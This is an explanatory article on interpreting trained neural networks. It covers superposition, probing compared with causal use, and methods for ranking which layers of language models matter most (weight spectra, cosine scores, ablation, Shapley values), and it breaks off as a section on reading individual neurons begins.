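# Working out what the most influential layers of a trained neural network encode

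## What it means to interpret a layer after training

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as the next word or a label. People write the program's general form, but most of its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers automatically, through small corrections, until the outputs fit many examples. Nobody decides what the network's intermediate steps should represent, so anyone who wants to know has to examine the trained network.

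Post-hoc interpretation means explaining a network after training when it wasn't built to be explainable. Other networks are designed to be interpretable. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes one such design, the concept bottleneck model, in which one layer has a separate unit for each concept that people named beforehand, and the rest of the network predicts from those units.

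### Layers, weights and activations

A network computes in successive stages called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The layer's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its outputs, called activations, change with the input.

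Take a layer with two neurons. Its input is a pair of numbers giving the strength of two concepts in a sentence, "past tense" and "plural subject". (A concept here is any property that people can name and that a layer may represent.) Suppose training has produced these weights:

neuron 1 = 0.6 × past + 0.8 × plural
neuron 2 = 0.8 × past − 0.6 × plural

To keep the arithmetic short the example leaves out the non-linear function, so activations can fall below zero.

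| Sentence | Past | Plural | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barked | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| The dogs bark | 0 | 5 | 4 | −3 |
| The dogs barked | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and their inputs do not come labelled.

The transformer, the design behind current large language models, connects its layers in a particular way. It first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers. Every layer then reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

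$$x_{l} = x_{l-1} + f_l(x_{l-1})$$

Layer $l$ receives a list of numbers, $x_{l-1}$, and adds its own output, $f_l(x_{l-1})$, to it. This running total is called the residual stream. If the stream holds (1, 2) and a layer contributes (2, 2), the next layer receives (3, 4). Some layers use attention, which moves information from one token to another, and others work on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this description to analyze very small transformers.

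Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, whatever layer 3 adds can still be there at layer 20, unless some layer in between cancels it. Finding that the stream encodes past tense after layer 20 therefore doesn't show that layer 20 contributed to that encoding.

### Directions and superposition

In the table, neuron 1 responds to both past tense and plural subjects. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic, and no single label fits it. But the two neurons together still give the strength of each feature. For "The dogs barked", 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 gives 4.2 + 0.8 = 5, which is the strength of the past tense, and 0.8 × neuron 1 − 0.6 × neuron 2 also gives 5, which is the strength of the plural subject.

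Each such weighted combination is a direction. Past tense has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and plural has (0.8, −0.6), and the activations are the sum of the two, each multiplied by its strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the general case as $x_{f_1}W_{f_1} + x_{f_2}W_{f_2} + \dots$, where $x_{f_i}$ is the strength of a concept and $W_{f_i}$ is its direction. A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis that networks mostly work this way. There is some reason to expect training to line concepts up with neurons where a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. There is much less reason to expect this in the residual stream, because one could rotate all the numbers there and undo the rotation in the weights that read them without changing what the network computes.

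The two directions in the example are at right angles, so the strength of one concept doesn't affect the reading of the other. With only two neurons, no third direction can be at right angles to both. Superposition is the hypothesis that layers store more concepts than they have neurons by letting directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent a third concept, "question", if the three directions are spread evenly, 120 degrees apart: past tense at (1, 0), plural at (−0.5, 0.87) and question at (−0.5, −0.87). A sentence with only past tense, at strength 4, gives the activations (4, 0). Reading off the three directions returns 4, −2 and −2, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero gives the correct strengths of 4, 0 and 0. If past tense and plural are both present at strength 4, each reads as 2 instead. If all three are present at strength 4, they cancel to (0, 0),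 the same activations as for a sentence with none of them.

Superposition is useful only when few concepts are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the condition as far fewer active concepts than neurons, and far fewer neurons than concepts. Elhage, Hume and their co-workers trained a tiny network to represent five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have far more room, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. It is less certain that large trained networks use superposition. *Open Problems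 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether superposition is true or merely useful to assume.

### Three meanings of "encodes"

Researchers often write that a layer encodes some concept X. They can mean any of the following:

- X is recoverable: someone with access to the activations can work out X from them.
- X is used: the network's output depends on what the layer holds about X.
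- X is a helpful description: people understand the layer better when they think of it in terms of X.

The easiest thing to establish is that a concept can be recovered from a layer's activations. Researchers usually do this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from those activations. But calling a concept recoverable is incomplete without saying by what means. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) therefore distinguishes statistical dependence between activations and a concept from decodability, which holds only relative to a stated family of readouts and a stated error. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of the retina. Its signals must contain the identity of the object in view, since the brain has no other visual source for it, but a simple linear readout can't extract it.

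Showing that a network uses a concept requires an intervention. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must activate on instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Removing a component, or replacing its output with a neutral value, is called ablation.

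In the two-neuron layer, X can be recoverable but unused. Suppose the next layer computes a tense score, 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2, and the output depends only on that score. For "The dogs barked" the score is 5. Deleting the plural direction changes the activations from (7, 1) to (3, 4), but the score is still 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The network makes no use of the plural, even though a probe would find it perfectly.

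Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same thing in a trained network. They further trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes in synthetic images, which it did without error. Such a network splits the image into patches, keeps a list of numbers for each patch, and predicts from one extra token that gathers information from the rest. In the final layers, a probe on a single patch containing a shape recovered the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy. Huang and Chang then tested what these activations cause by activation patching, which copies activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another. When they copied the final-layer activations for the shape patches from a two-shape image into the run on a one-shape image, the network still answered one.

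The middle layers showed the reverse. Probes recovered the count poorly from the shape patches there, yet copying one patch from one image to the other could change the answer from one to two, even though that patch contained the same shape in both images. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still collecting the count from the patches in the middle layers and has finished by the final layers. The experiment covers only one network and 20 pairs of images, but one clear case is enough to show that information can be recoverable without being used. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had already reported that language models encode linguistic properties incidentally, when the task doesn't need them.

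The label "unused" also needs care, because a network may use information at one point in its computation but not at another. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets correctly. On four harder versions of the task, a probe accounted for 71 to 89 per cent of the variation in nesting depth, but deleting the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the one matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link. In an experiment reported in the appendix, however, removing probe-aligned directions from the quantities that determine where the model attends made attention to the matching bracket collapse, so the model did use those directions there.

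Calling a description helpful is a different sort of claim, because it is partly about the people who use the description. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) discusses an image classifier that appeared to have learned "airplane" while learning to recognise hangars and airfields. The evidence was that the image regions that activated a neuron matched the regions that contained planes. The neuron may equally be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars, which appear in much the same regions as planes in ordinary photographs of airfields. "Airplane" could still be the better label for someone who wants to predict how the neuron will respond.

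Sharkey and colleagues note that looking at the inputs that most activate a direction often yields a plausible explanation, even when someone picked the direction arbitrarily. A plausible explanation may therefore lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which it matches what the network actually computes. A null model is a case where nothing has been learned, such as a network with random weights. If a method finds meaning in a null model, then finding meaning in a trained network is weak evidence that the network learned it.

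### What "high-weight" can mean

Interpretation usually starts with the layers that matter most. "High-weight" is a poor name for them because it could mean large weights, large activations or a large effect on the output. The two-neuron layer is enough to show that these need not occur together.

An analyst can learn little from the size of a layer's weights or activations without knowing what the following layers use. If we multiply all the layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten, the activations for "The dogs barked" grow from (7, 1) to (70, 10), but the tense score is still 5 and the network computes exactly what it did before. If we instead leave the weights alone and raise the strength of the plural from 5 to 50, the activations change to (43, −26), but the tense score is still 25.8 − 20.8 = 5.

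Here, a layer's impact means its effect on the output, so a high-impact layer is one whose removal or alteration greatly changes the network's performance on a stated task. How to measure that effect is a separate problem. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measures it as the change in probability of the words that express a concept, and breaks it down into three factors.

A part of a network can also have a clear meaning but little effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a neuron's selectivity, or how much more strongly it responds to one kind of input than to others, was a poor guide to its importance for the task. The paper also cites interpretable neurons that did change the output when manipulated. An analyst who picks layers because they are easy to interpret may end up explaining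 parts that have little effect.

### The working loop

In practice the work goes round in a loop, which the two-neuron layer can illustrate from start to finish.

1. **Choose a layer.** Normally this is one with a high impact on the task. Here there is only one.
2. **Observe.** Record activations for many inputs. Going from "The dog barked" to "The dogs barked", neuron 1 rises from 3 to 7. In a real layer the analyst needs help at this point, from a probe if the concept has a name already, or from a sparse autoencoder if it has none. The latter is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few learned directions out of many.
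3. **Guess.** State what the layer encodes, in a form that could turn out wrong: "neuron 1 encodes the plural and nothing else." If so, switching it off should leave the tense score alone.
4. **Intervene.** Set neuron 1 to zero. The activations become (0, 1) and the tense score drops from 5 to 0.8. The guess was wrong.
5. **Revise.** Perhaps the plural lies along the direction (0.8, −0.6). Deleting that direction should spare the tense score, and it does. Whether any other part of a larger network uses the plural is still open, and calls for another round with a different output.

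Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which researchers decompose a network, describe its parts and validate the descriptions. They add that papers rarely show this cycle, only the resulting description, and that researchers in the field have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Those researchers stopped after the third of the steps above.

The first step, choosing what to study, can also be revised. Hu and colleagues argue that the object of study, whether a neuron, a direction or a whole layer, is itself a hypothesis. The layer is a doubtful choice. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some representations in language models spread over several layers, and that whole layers are too coarse a unit for explaining what a network does. An investigation that starts by choosing a layer may therefore end with a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together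 carry out one task and often come from different layers.

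## Finding the layers that matter most

Measures for finding a network's high-impact layers differ greatly in how much computation they need. Those that need the least use only the weights. Others require running the network on sample inputs and recording what each layer does to them, and the most demanding require running it repeatedly with different layers removed. A measure that needs little computation is useful only if it predicts what happens when someone alters the layer, and such measures usually predict this badly.

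In a transformer, attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on each token separately. Most researchers count each pair as one layer and number the layers starting from the input.

### Properties of the weights

A layer's weights form a matrix, $W$, and the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ describe how strongly the layer stretches its input along different directions. Martin and Mahoney fitted the distribution of these eigenvalues with a power law:

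$$\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\rho(\lambda)$ is how common eigenvalues of size $\lambda$ are. Eigenvalues twice as large are four times rarer if the exponent $\alpha$ is 2, and sixteen times rarer if it is 4. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports that the exponent lay between 2 and 4 for 70 to 80 per cent of nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 network designs, and that networks with smaller exponents tended to perform better on unseen data. Later statements of the theory give 2 to 6 as the range for a well-trained layer. An exponent below this range suggests that the layer has memorised its training data, and one above it suggests too little training.

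The exponent can be computed without data or running the network, but Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, found that either the exponent or the accuracy can change greatly without the other. They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks reached about 97 per cent accuracy, with exponents in the good range of 2 to 6. Then they overwrote one layer at a time with untrained weights. Many networks stayed accurate although the altered layer's exponent moved far outside the range. Others lost most of their accuracy while the exponent stayed at around 5. A small share of layers with purely random weights also had exponents in the good range, so a good exponent doesn't show that a layer has learned anything.

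In 2025 Yu and colleagues reported that a language model's fluency depends critically on a very small number of individual weights, which they called super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms this for two sizes of OLMo, an openly released language model. However, setting the largest weights to zero did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it. The largest weights in the Qwen model are bigger (1.20) than those in the smaller OLMo model (0.83), so sorting weights by size can't identify super weights. A weight's importance seems to depend on whether it helps produce unusually large activations, which one can see only by running the network.

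### Comparing a layer's input with its output

The next cheapest measure does run the network, but only once per input. It compares the residual stream before a layer, $x$, with the stream after it, $y$, and averages the result over all tokens in the sample:

$$\text{cosine score} = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The score is 0 if the layer leaves the direction of the stream unchanged and 1 if the layer turns the stream through a right angle. Suppose a layer receives (10, 0) and adds (0, 1), giving (10, 1). The product $x \cdot y$ is 100, and the lengths are 10 and √101, or about 10.05. The cosine is about 100/100.5 = 0.995, so the score is about 0.005.

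Several groups have used this score to decide which layers they can delete, on the assumption that a layer that hardly changes its input can't matter much. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that the assumption can fail completely. Their theorem says that for any labelled set of distinct inputs, and any score above zero, however small, there is a transformer that

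- classifies every input correctly,
- has a layer with exactly that score, the lowest in the network, and
- gets every input wrong once that layer is gone.

The proof works by building the transformer. A simplified version needs only three layers and a stream of three numbers. The network answers A if the first number ends up larger than the second, and B otherwise. The correct answer is A.

| Step | Stream afterwards | Cosine score |
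|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 10 to the third number | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 |
| Layer 3 adds ten times the first number to the first, and takes 10 from the third | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 |

Deleting layer 2 makes the network answer B, even though its cosine score makes it the obvious layer to delete. Without layer 2, the first number is still 0 when it reaches layer 3, and ten times 0 is 0, so the stream ends as (0, 1, 0). Replacing the tens with hundreds lowers layer 2's score to 0.00005, but deleting it still makes the network answer B.

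The construction depends on layer 3 amplifying layer 2's small change into a large one. It also depends on the third number, which doesn't affect the answer. That number makes the stream vector so long that layer 2's contribution barely changes its direction, and it gives the other two layers high scores for changing something irrelevant. Both effects could plausibly occur in a trained network, where much of what the stream holds is irrelevant to any particular task. But the theorem shows only that such networks can exist, and experiments are needed to determine how closely trained networks resemble them.

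### Resetting a layer to its starting values

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) saved the random starting weights of image classifiers, trained the networks as usual, and then reset one layer to its starting weights while leaving the others as trained. They called a layer critical if resetting it ruined the network's performance and ambient if it made little difference. In a second version of the test, they gave the layer fresh random weights instead.

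In a small network with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to the weights it had before training seriously reduced accuracy only for the first layer. Presumably the layers around each of the others had adapted to its particular starting weights. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not obviously predict whether the layer was critical, which is another reason not to judge layers by their weights.

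The pattern depended on the design of the network and on how hard the task was. Wider networks had more robust upper layers. In VGG networks, which pass images through a plain sequence of layers, the critical ones sat near the input. In ResNets, which have a residual stream like a transformer's, they were spread through the network. Resetting one block of a 50-layer ResNet raised its error on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, from 34.7 to 38.5 per cent on average. For a 152-layer ResNet the rise was only from 31.7 to 32.4 per cent. (These averages leave out the first block of each stage, where the image changes size.)

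A reset measures what training added to a layer, which is slightly different from what the layer does. An ambient layer may still pass on and mix information the network needs, using weights that training didn't have to improve. The test also requires the starting weights, which developers often don't publish. Mason-Williams and colleagues had to use fresh random weights for most of the larger networks they studied.

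### Removing one layer at a time

A transformer layer is easy to remove. Without the layer's addition to the residual stream, $x_l = x_{l-1}$, so the next layer receives the removed layer's input. An analyst removes each layer in turn, reruns the whole test and records how the result changes.

Early experiments of this kind suggested that few layers matter much on their own. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely worsened the model's predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tried deleting layers and swapping neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original prediction accuracy, but interfering with the first layer was again catastrophic. Swapping two middle layers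 did less harm than deleting one.

These experiments measured how well the models predicted ordinary text. For a stated task, Hinostroza and colleagues propose a score that corrects for guessing:

$$\text{relevance} = 1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\ 0)}{\max(A - r,\ 0)}$$

The score for layer $l$ is $1 - (A_{-l} - r)/(A - r)$, where $A$ is the accuracy of the full network, $A_{-l}$ is its accuracy without the layer, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose removing a layer lowers accuracy from 75 to 35 per cent on questions with four choices. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so accuracy falls from 50 points above chance to 10. The score is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8, even though the network still gets nearly half as many answers right as before. A score of 1 means that the network does no better than guessing without the layer. If accuracy had instead risen to 80 per cent, the score would have been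 1 − 55/50 = −0.1. A negative score means that the network does better without the layer. The score has no useful meaning if the full network does no better than chance.

Hinostroza and colleagues used this score to test the cosine score on three language models, Mistral, Pythia and OLMo, with ten datasets. The cosine score failed most clearly on layer 16 of OLMo, which it rated as unimportant. Removing that layer lowered accuracy by 66 per cent on average, and to chance on a set of science-exam questions. They also compared the two scores across the 28 middle layers of each model. This left out the first two and last two layers, which are easy to recognise as important, and kept the ones where an analyst would need help. The correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy, which would be close to −1 if the cosine score were a good substitute, was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in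 Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo.

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the layers by each measure, and the cosine score gave the wrong rank in 93.8 per cent of cases. This is hardly better than a random order, which would misplace about 96 per cent of the layers. But requiring an exact match among 28 layers is a strict test, because layers with nearly equal effects can swap ranks by chance. When they counted only substantial errors, the figure was 53.6 per cent.

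The layers that matter most vary a good deal between tasks when their importance is measured by accuracy. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41 per cent on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1 per cent on a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on the mathematics by about 25 per cent and lowered it on the programming by about 6 per cent. He et al. had concluded that the same layers matter whatever the task, but they relied on cosine scores, which were the wrong measure.

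Later results also cast doubt on a suggestion by Gromov and colleagues that reasoning needs nearly all of a model's layers. They had pruned a model, permanently deleting parts of it, in order of cosine score, and its performance on reasoning tasks fell at once. When Hinostroza and colleagues instead pruned Llama 3 8B in order of measured relevance, it kept over 75 per cent accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with 22 per cent of its layers gone, compared with 79 per cent for the full model.

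Pruning is also a practical test of a ranking. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the model and measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks, which was 70.0 per cent before pruning. It fell to 67.5 per cent when they chose the layers by accuracy on each benchmark's own training questions, and to 59.5 per cent when they used the cosine score. But a ranking based on one kind of data may not work for another. When they chose the layers by accuracy on C4, a collection of web text, the average fell to 50.2 per cent, well below the result with the cosine score. The accuracy-based method is also much slower, taking 4.6 hours on average, while the cosine score takes under nine minutes.

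### Sampled Shapley values

Removing layers one at a time can miss layers that compensate for each other. Suppose a network has two layers, and its accuracy is 80 per cent with both, 80 with either one alone, and 30 with neither. Removing just one doesn't change the accuracy, so each gets an impact of zero, even though removing both lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by adding a layer to every possible set of the others and averaging the gains:

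$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ layers, $S$ is a set of layers that leaves out layer $i$, and $v(S)$ is the network's performance with only the layers in $S$. In the two-layer example, either layer adds 50 points if it is added first and nothing if it is added second. Each case has a weight of one half, so each layer gets 25 points, and together they account for all 50.

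There are too many sets of layers to test them all. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) counted attention and feed-forward layers separately, which gives Llama 3 8B 64 layers and more than 10¹⁹ possible sets. They removed at most four layers at a time, because with many layers missing the model performs at chance and restoring one makes no difference. They also removed only consecutive layers, assuming that nearby layers affect each other most, which left about 250 sets to test.

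They used this method to study three models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. A few layers near the input, which they called cornerstone layers, had much higher values than the rest. They also removed layers one at a time as a check.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornerstone layers (numbered from 0) | attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 1 | attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 3 | attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 1 |
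| Top three layers' share of all Shapley value | 29.1% | 37.0% | 37.5% |
| Average drop from removing one cornerstone layer | 29.3% | 36.7% | 23.5% |
| Average drop from removing one other layer | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

In the two Llama models, the loss of one cornerstone layer often reduced performance to guessing. Mixtral, whose feed-forward layers each contain eight alternative sub-networks, stayed above chance on five of the six tasks. (The third cornerstone layer in Mixtral is uncertain, since the paper's text gives it as feed-forward layer 3 and its table as 1.)

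Single removals thus picked out much the same layers as the Shapley values did, with less computation. The shortcuts used to estimate the Shapley values may partly explain this agreement. With at most four layers missing, the method is close to single removal, and it can't detect two layers at opposite ends of the network that back each other up. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi acknowledge that their sampling may bias the estimates. The Shapley value is in principle the best suited of these measures to finding backups, but computing it in full for a large network is infeasible.

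### The task and the scoring change the ranking

The cornerstone layers are all near the input, but OLMo's layer 16 is in the middle. The importance of middle and later layers is more striking in mathematics. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed each layer in turn from Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B and tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems, one at grade-school level and one harder. The critical layer in Qwen was 23, and removing the layers around it had smaller effects. The critical layers in Llama were 15 and 18. Removing critical layers lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 per cent.

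On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, no layer stood out in the same way, and the largest drops were between 10 and 30 per cent. Factual knowledge could still have a location, since researchers using causal tracing, a form of activation patching, have placed it largely in feed-forward layers around the middle of such models. Several layers may hold the same facts, or each contribute to recalling them, so losing any one layer does limited damage.

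Nepal and colleagues also tested whether further training changes which layers are critical. For each model family, they compared the base model, which had learned only to predict text, with three versions trained further: one to follow instructions, one by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and one by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The same layers were critical in all four models and at all five levels of difficulty. An analyst may therefore be able to reuse a ranking made on the base model for versions trained from it. The evidence covers only two model families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

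One likely reason Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi found nothing comparable in the middle of a closely related Llama model is the way they scored the answers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the same questions with different scoring methods. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Under likelihood-based scoring, the model writes nothing, and the evaluator checks which of the offered answers the model assigns the highest probability. Only the first few layers mattered under this method. Under generation-based scoring, the model writes out a response ending in an answer, and removing middle and deep layers caused large drops in the score too.

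The effect of removing a layer also depended heavily on the task. When Llama had to look up stored key-value pairs, removing one of its first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing later ones did almost nothing. On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test that Song and colleagues scored by likelihood, the worst loss was only about 0.06. The same model lost 0.6 or more on written solutions to grade-school problems. The two sets of problems differ, so not all of that gap is due to scoring.

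Song and colleagues take the difference to mean that deeper layers support multi-step reasoning and coherence over long stretches of text. The length of the problems could explain part of it. If removing a layer leaves each step of a solution correct 95 per cent of the time, a 20-step solution is right only 36 per cent of the time, while a one-step question is barely affected. Length wouldn't explain why layer 23 of Qwen matters so much more than most of the others, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating a larger drop on long problems as proof that a layer specialises in reasoning.

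The two groups seem to disagree about distillation. Song and colleagues say that it spreads reasoning more evenly over the layers, whereas Nepal and colleagues find that the critical layers stay the same. Both could be right if distillation makes a model more robust without changing which layers are critical. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the distilled Llama was slightly more robust than the original in its deeper layers but still vulnerable in the early and middle ones.

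### Why removal can mislead

Even a careful removal experiment only measures how the network performs without a layer. The resulting change in performance can overstate or understate what the layer contributes when it is present.

Removing a layer understates its contribution if later layers compensate for the loss. Suppose a layer normally adds 4 points to the network's score for the right answer, and a later layer adds 1. If the later layer adds 4 when the first is removed, the total falls only from 5 to 4, so the first layer appears to contribute 1 point instead of 4. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, and Rushing and Nanda have studied it as self-repair. Lad and colleagues suspect that the residual stream encourages this redundancy by giving information many paths through the network.

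The ranking changes as layers are removed, which is one sign of these dependencies. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned Mistral one layer at a time on mathematics problems, layer 17 went from moderately to highly important after later layers were removed. Layer 31 became less important after they removed layer 23. They speculate that layer 31 had been correcting harm done by layer 23, which would fit with the rise in accuracy when layer 23 was removed. Removing the eight lowest-ranked layers together left an accuracy of 0.22, while ranking the layers again after each removal led to a different set of eight and an accuracy of 0.44. Zhang, Bengio and Singer had found the same problem in image classifiers, which performed badly when all the ambient layers were reset together, even though resetting any one of them alone did little damage.

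The opposite error arises because later layers were trained on a residual stream that contained the missing layer's output. If they fail without it, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of any particular information. This is most likely with the first layer. Lad and colleagues suggest that it acts less like a normal layer than like an extension of the embedding, the step that turns each token into numbers. Removing it disrupts every layer after it. They also suspect that GPT-2 tolerated removals better than Pythia partly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it had already been trained to work with some parts missing.

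Retraining gives a rough idea of how much of the damage from deleting layers comes from giving the remaining layers unfamiliar input. After deleting a quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers, Hinostroza and colleagues trained the remainder for up to ten passes over the data. Performance then hardly depended on how they had chosen the layers, and even a random choice was competitive. When they deleted half the layers, the choice mattered more. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score, the retrained model averaged 42.2 after accuracy-based deletion and 20.5 after random deletion. Retraining can adapt the remaining layers to their new input, but it can also teach them to do what the missing layer did, so recovery doesn't prove that the layer was unimportant.

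### What the ranking leaves open

Ranking layers by influence helps an analyst choose which ones to study, but doesn't reveal what they encode. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi hypothesize that cornerstone layers process the initial embeddings and provide the basis for all later processing. Their evidence is that these layers are near the input and that removing them damages the model's performance. Layers near the input with a different function would produce the same pattern.

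Nepal and colleagues also tried to work out what the critical layers for mathematics do. They sorted the tokens of a long prompt into groups with similar activations after the first layer and after each later one, then measured how well the groupings agreed. The agreement fell sharply around the critical layers on mathematics, but it hardly fell at all on factual questions. They conjecture that the critical layers relate different types of token to each other, such as numbers and operators. They call the analysis exploratory, and it used a single prompt for each task.

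The sample answers show the risk of naming a layer after the test whose score drops when it is removed. One problem asks how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. Without layer 23, the Qwen model still finds the speed, 0.4 pages per minute, and sets up the right division, 120 ÷ 0.4, but gives the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Without layer 15, the Llama model gives 20 ÷ 8 as 4 and 480 ÷ 60 as 96. Both models plan the solution correctly but get the arithmetic wrong. An analyst who saw only the fall in accuracy might well have called these reasoning layers, though two answers are far too few to settle what the layers do.

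## Reading a layer neuron by neuron

Once a layer is chosen, the most direct way to find out what it encodes is to look at what makes each of its neurons respond. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes this as the oldest tool of interpretability and says the field has largely abandoned it. A single neuron can mix several meanings, researchers had no stated threshold for when a response counts, and readings from one study did not carry over to the next. Many researchers now use probes or sparse autoencoders instead. But reading neurons directly requires no second trained model, and the analyst can test a reading by switching off the neuron. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped persuade the field that neurons are hard to read argued that most of them are not, which started a public dispute about the method.

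*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example of a successful reading. A neuron stands for "blue" if its activation is high at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when raised or lowered. It is easy to find inputs that excite a neuron, but harder to show that the neuron stays quiet elsewhere or that the model uses it.

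### Finding a name and trying to break it

The analyst starts by running many inputs through the network, recording a neuron's activation on each and keeping the inputs with the highest activations. These are the neuron's top-activating examples. If the top 20 photographs all show dogs on grass, the neuron may respond to dogs, to fur or to grass.

To narrow this down, the analyst can synthesise an input that excites the neuron, a technique with the name feature visualisation. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image a little, in whatever way raises the activation most:

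$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x a(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The gradient, $\nabla_x a(x)$, gives how much a small change to each pixel would raise the activation. If the resulting picture is full of fur and has no green, the grass was probably incidental. Without further constraints the picture tends to look like noise, so analysts usually add penalties that favour natural-looking images, and part of what they see comes from those penalties. The technique is much harder to use on text because nobody can change a word by a small amount, so readings of language models rely mainly on collected examples.

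Feature visualisation of a polysemantic neuron can produce an input that blends several concepts. In the two-neuron layer from the start of this account, neuron 1 was 0.6 × past + 0.8 × plural. Of all inputs of length 5, (3, 4) excites it most, giving 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. A purely past-tense input, (5, 0), gives only 3, and a purely plural one, (0, 5), gives 4. An analyst who saw only the synthesised blend might look for a single concept to explain it.

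The analyst then names what the examples and the picture have in common, and looks for inputs that would show that the name is wrong. For "dog", these could include hairless dogs, cartoon dogs and fur coats. If the neuron responds to fur coats but not to hairless dogs, "dog" is the wrong name for it.

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* applied both techniques to CLIP, a system that links images with text, and found most of the neurons in one version readily interpretable. One of them responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. OpenAI regarded neurons like this as responding to several distinct cases around a common theme, but it would be as reasonable to say that this neuron has three meanings. The examples fit either description, and much of the argument in 2026 was about such cases.

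### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

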